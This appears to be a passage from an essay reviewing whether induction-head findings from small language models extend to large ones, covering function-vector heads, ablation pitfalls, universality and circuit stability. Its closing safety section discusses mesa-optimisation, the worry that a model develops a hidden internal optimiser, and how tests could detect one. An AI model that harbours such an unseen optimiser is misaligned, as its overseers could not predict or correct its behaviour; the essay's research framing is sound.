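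FV heads partly fit the alternative, because they matter more for few-shot accuracy in larger models. But they became strong only after about 34 billion tokens, long after the phase change. They better fit another 2022 caution, that the mechanisms behind in-context learning might change later in training while the token-loss difference stays flat. The HAPAX experiments suggest that the early jump itself still comes mostly from literal repetition.

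### What carried over and what didn't

Induction heads clearly exist in larger models. They also help these models predict later tokens. Removing them reduces the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads does, at least in models from a few hundred million to 7 billion parameters.

Induction heads remain important for tasks that consist of recognising repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports ablating all the induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models that had to predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. The largest model may have had other ways to do the task, although one model is weak evidence for a trend.

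The idea that induction heads produce most few-shot performance did not carry over to large models, but it had not been shown in small models either. The 2022 ablations measured token loss, not accuracy on few-shot tasks. Even in Pythia 70M, removing FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing induction heads did.

### Four sources of error

Yin and Steinhardt argue that the most important error was using token-loss difference to measure few-shot ability. It is a poor proxy because it stays the same across model sizes while few-shot gains often grow. This error has little to do with extrapolation, since someone who studied only large models could have made it too.

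Correlated components can also make ablation results misleading in models of any size. Removing induction heads removes some FV heads too, so damage from losing the FV heads can be wrongly attributed to induction. Protecting the top FV heads during an ablation controls for this overlap, but there could be others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes heads that help a model recognise which labels are possible in a task. The top induction heads overlap with these heads, which would help explain why removing the induction heads is so damaging.

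Of the four errors, only a change in relative importance is specifically about scale. Even if a measurement on a small model used the right measure and had no confounding, it would be wrong about a large model in which other mechanisms contributed more to in-context learning. The few-shot results suggest that this change happened somewhere between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, although the smallest models are so bad at few-shot tasks that the size of the change is hard to judge.

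Architecture can also affect how much a model relies on induction heads. Kapl and colleagues' grown and looped models depend on them more than an ordinary model of the same depth does, and gain more from context. Given eight solved examples, the model grown by copying layers was about 7 percentage points more accurate on maths word problems than the ordinary one. So a result from a small model may fail to transfer to a large one because their architectures differ, even if size makes no difference.

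Finally, the definition of an induction head can shift between the evidence and the conclusion. The evidence is about heads that copy identical tokens, but the conclusion also covers heads that match by similarity. In large models these are often different heads, so a finding about the first kind can hold at every model size and still be weak evidence about the second.

### Universality

Universality is the hypothesis that different neural networks learn the same features and circuits. Olsson and colleagues quote an earlier series of articles on vision models, which compares the question to anatomy. If every animal species had completely unrelated anatomy, studying one would teach us little about the others. If the strongest form of universality were true, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features that recur across models. If universality were mostly false, they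 would have to study a handful of important models one by one and hope these didn't change every year.

The 2022 paper presents the induction head as a universal attention pattern. Because the weights behind the pattern are also understood, the paper extends this claim to the circuit. Yin and Steinhardt say their results challenge strong versions of universality, since induction heads and FV heads both matter for few-shot accuracy in smaller models, but their importance diverges as models get larger.

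Their challenge doesn't affect the claim that the same components recur. Induction heads occur in all 12 of their models, and adding function vectors restored most of the lost accuracy in most of them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* reports that the three groups of heads behind the off-by-one addition rule also occur in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though one group was weaker in Mistral. But these models are all similar in size, so comparing them can't show what happens with scale.

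The results do count against the stronger claim that a component which recurs across models also accounts for the same share of a behavior in each. The 2022 hypothesis depends on this claim because it is that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning. A complete catalogue of the heads that recur in every model could still leave open which of them matter most in a given model.

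### Circuits that stay the same

The best evidence on the other side comes from Tigges and colleagues, who looked for the circuits, or parts of a model, that perform four simple tasks. They studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, giving an end year later than the start year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

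Their most detailed analysis is of the naming task. A model reads something like "After Anna and Ben met, Anna gave a book to" and should continue with "Ben". In Pythia 160M, the circuit has three steps:

1. Induction heads provide information about the repeated name. (Most larger models also use heads that detect duplicate tokens.)
2. A middle group of heads uses this information to direct later heads to the right name.
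3. Those later heads copy "Ben", while others lower the probability of the name that occurs more often.

For each step, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of disabling the expected heads by the effect of disabling all the heads that could have supplied the same information. A high share means the model relies on the expected heads, while a model that uses a different algorithm should have a low share. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

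The algorithm remained stable even as the heads that carried it out changed. In Pythia 160M, one head began to copy names after 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. When heads stopped doing their part, others took over, and the model continued to do the task. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more parts. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

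This is a success for generalising from small models, and induction heads are part of it. However, the models all belong to one family, with the same training data and a similar architecture and training setup. The tasks are ones that small models can do, and every model except the smallest ended up performing about equally well. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which small models can't solve and which allow more solutions, would show different trends. They also didn't look for circuits in the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, because of the cost. These two models learned the naming task at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter one, more slowly than the sizes in between.

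The result doesn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's, although both studies rely largely on Pythia. If a small model already does a task as well as a large one, it isn't surprising that both do it the same way. But few-shot learning covers many tasks, and larger models are better at a lot of them. We can't find the source of that extra ability by studying a small model that lacks it.

### Does the function-vector result extend further?

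The same caution applies to FV heads. The largest model in which researchers have directly compared the two kinds of head by ablation, among the studies discussed here, has 7 billion parameters. Other kinds of evidence reach larger models but answer different questions:

| Evidence | Largest model |
|---|---|
| Ablation of induction heads and FV heads, compared directly | Llama 2 7B |
| Ablation of induction heads, compared with random heads | InternLM2-20B |
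| Removal of unimportant heads, with induction scores for those that remain | OPT-66B |
| Identification of FV heads by their causal effect | Qwen 2.5 72B |

Opiełka and colleagues found that a few heads in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters have a measurable causal effect on few-shot answers, while most have almost none. This shows that FV heads exist in models of that size, but not how much few-shot accuracy would remain without them, or without induction heads instead.

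The importance of FV heads grows from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Extrapolating that it is even greater at 700 billion is a better argument than the one from 2022, because it extends a trend in ablation effects rather than a similarity between curves. But it still assumes that no other mechanism takes over, and most of the trend comes from a single model family. Kapl and colleagues also tested models of different sizes, but those models differ in training budget too, and the largest also differs in training text, tokenizer and context length. This makes them more useful for checking whether a result is robust than for measuring how it changes with size.

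FV heads may also be several mechanisms. Wang found heads that respond to the examples but oppose the correct answer, and none of the heads that carry the off-by-one rule in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* are FV heads. If larger models can do more tasks, they may use more mechanisms that the FV score misses.

No well-known study seems to compare the two kinds of head in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP weights for each token. Kapl and colleagues cite work on looped models of this type, whose advantage grows with longer contexts and more examples, but we can't tell from a gain in performance which heads produce it.

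The same is true of models trained to reason at length before answering. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that such training produces new specialised attention heads. Fine-tuning on examples and distillation (training on another model's outputs) add stable heads over time, while a form of reinforcement learning activates relatively few heads and prunes many of them as the reward changes. The paper doesn't compare induction heads with FV heads, but it is a reason not to assume that a result from a base model still holds after further training, even when the model's size stays the same.

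### What is at stake for safety

Olsson and colleagues did the 2022 work in the hope that reverse engineering neural networks might help researchers be confident that the networks are safe. They connect in-context learning to safety in two ways. A model's behaviour can change in response to its input after training, so its behaviour in training may be a poor guide to what it does after a long context. Some researchers also worried that in-context learning might work through mesa-optimisation, in which a model develops its own internal optimisation algorithm.

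*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports no evidence of mesa-optimizers, but it qualifies its claim that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning with "at least in small models". This qualification matters because mesa-optimizers are mainly a concern in more capable models.

A two-layer attention-only model gains about as much from context as a large one, mostly by copying. Such a gain therefore isn't by itself evidence of mesa-optimization (an internal optimiser) in a model of any size.

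It gives much less support to the claim that large models don't contain such an optimiser. If the optimiser needs many layers or MLPs to work, a small attention-only model would lack it whether or not large models have it. The measurements on the large models wouldn't help much either, because prefix-matching scores only identify heads that attend in a particular way, and loss curves only show how well a model predicts. A 40-layer model with both induction heads and an internal optimiser might produce the same measurements as one with induction heads but no optimiser.

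Researchers could rule out an optimiser in a large model only by running a test on that model that could detect one. They could use small models to help develop the test, for example by training a small model to contain an optimiser and checking that the test finds it. They would still need to show that the test works on larger models, where the optimiser might take a different form.
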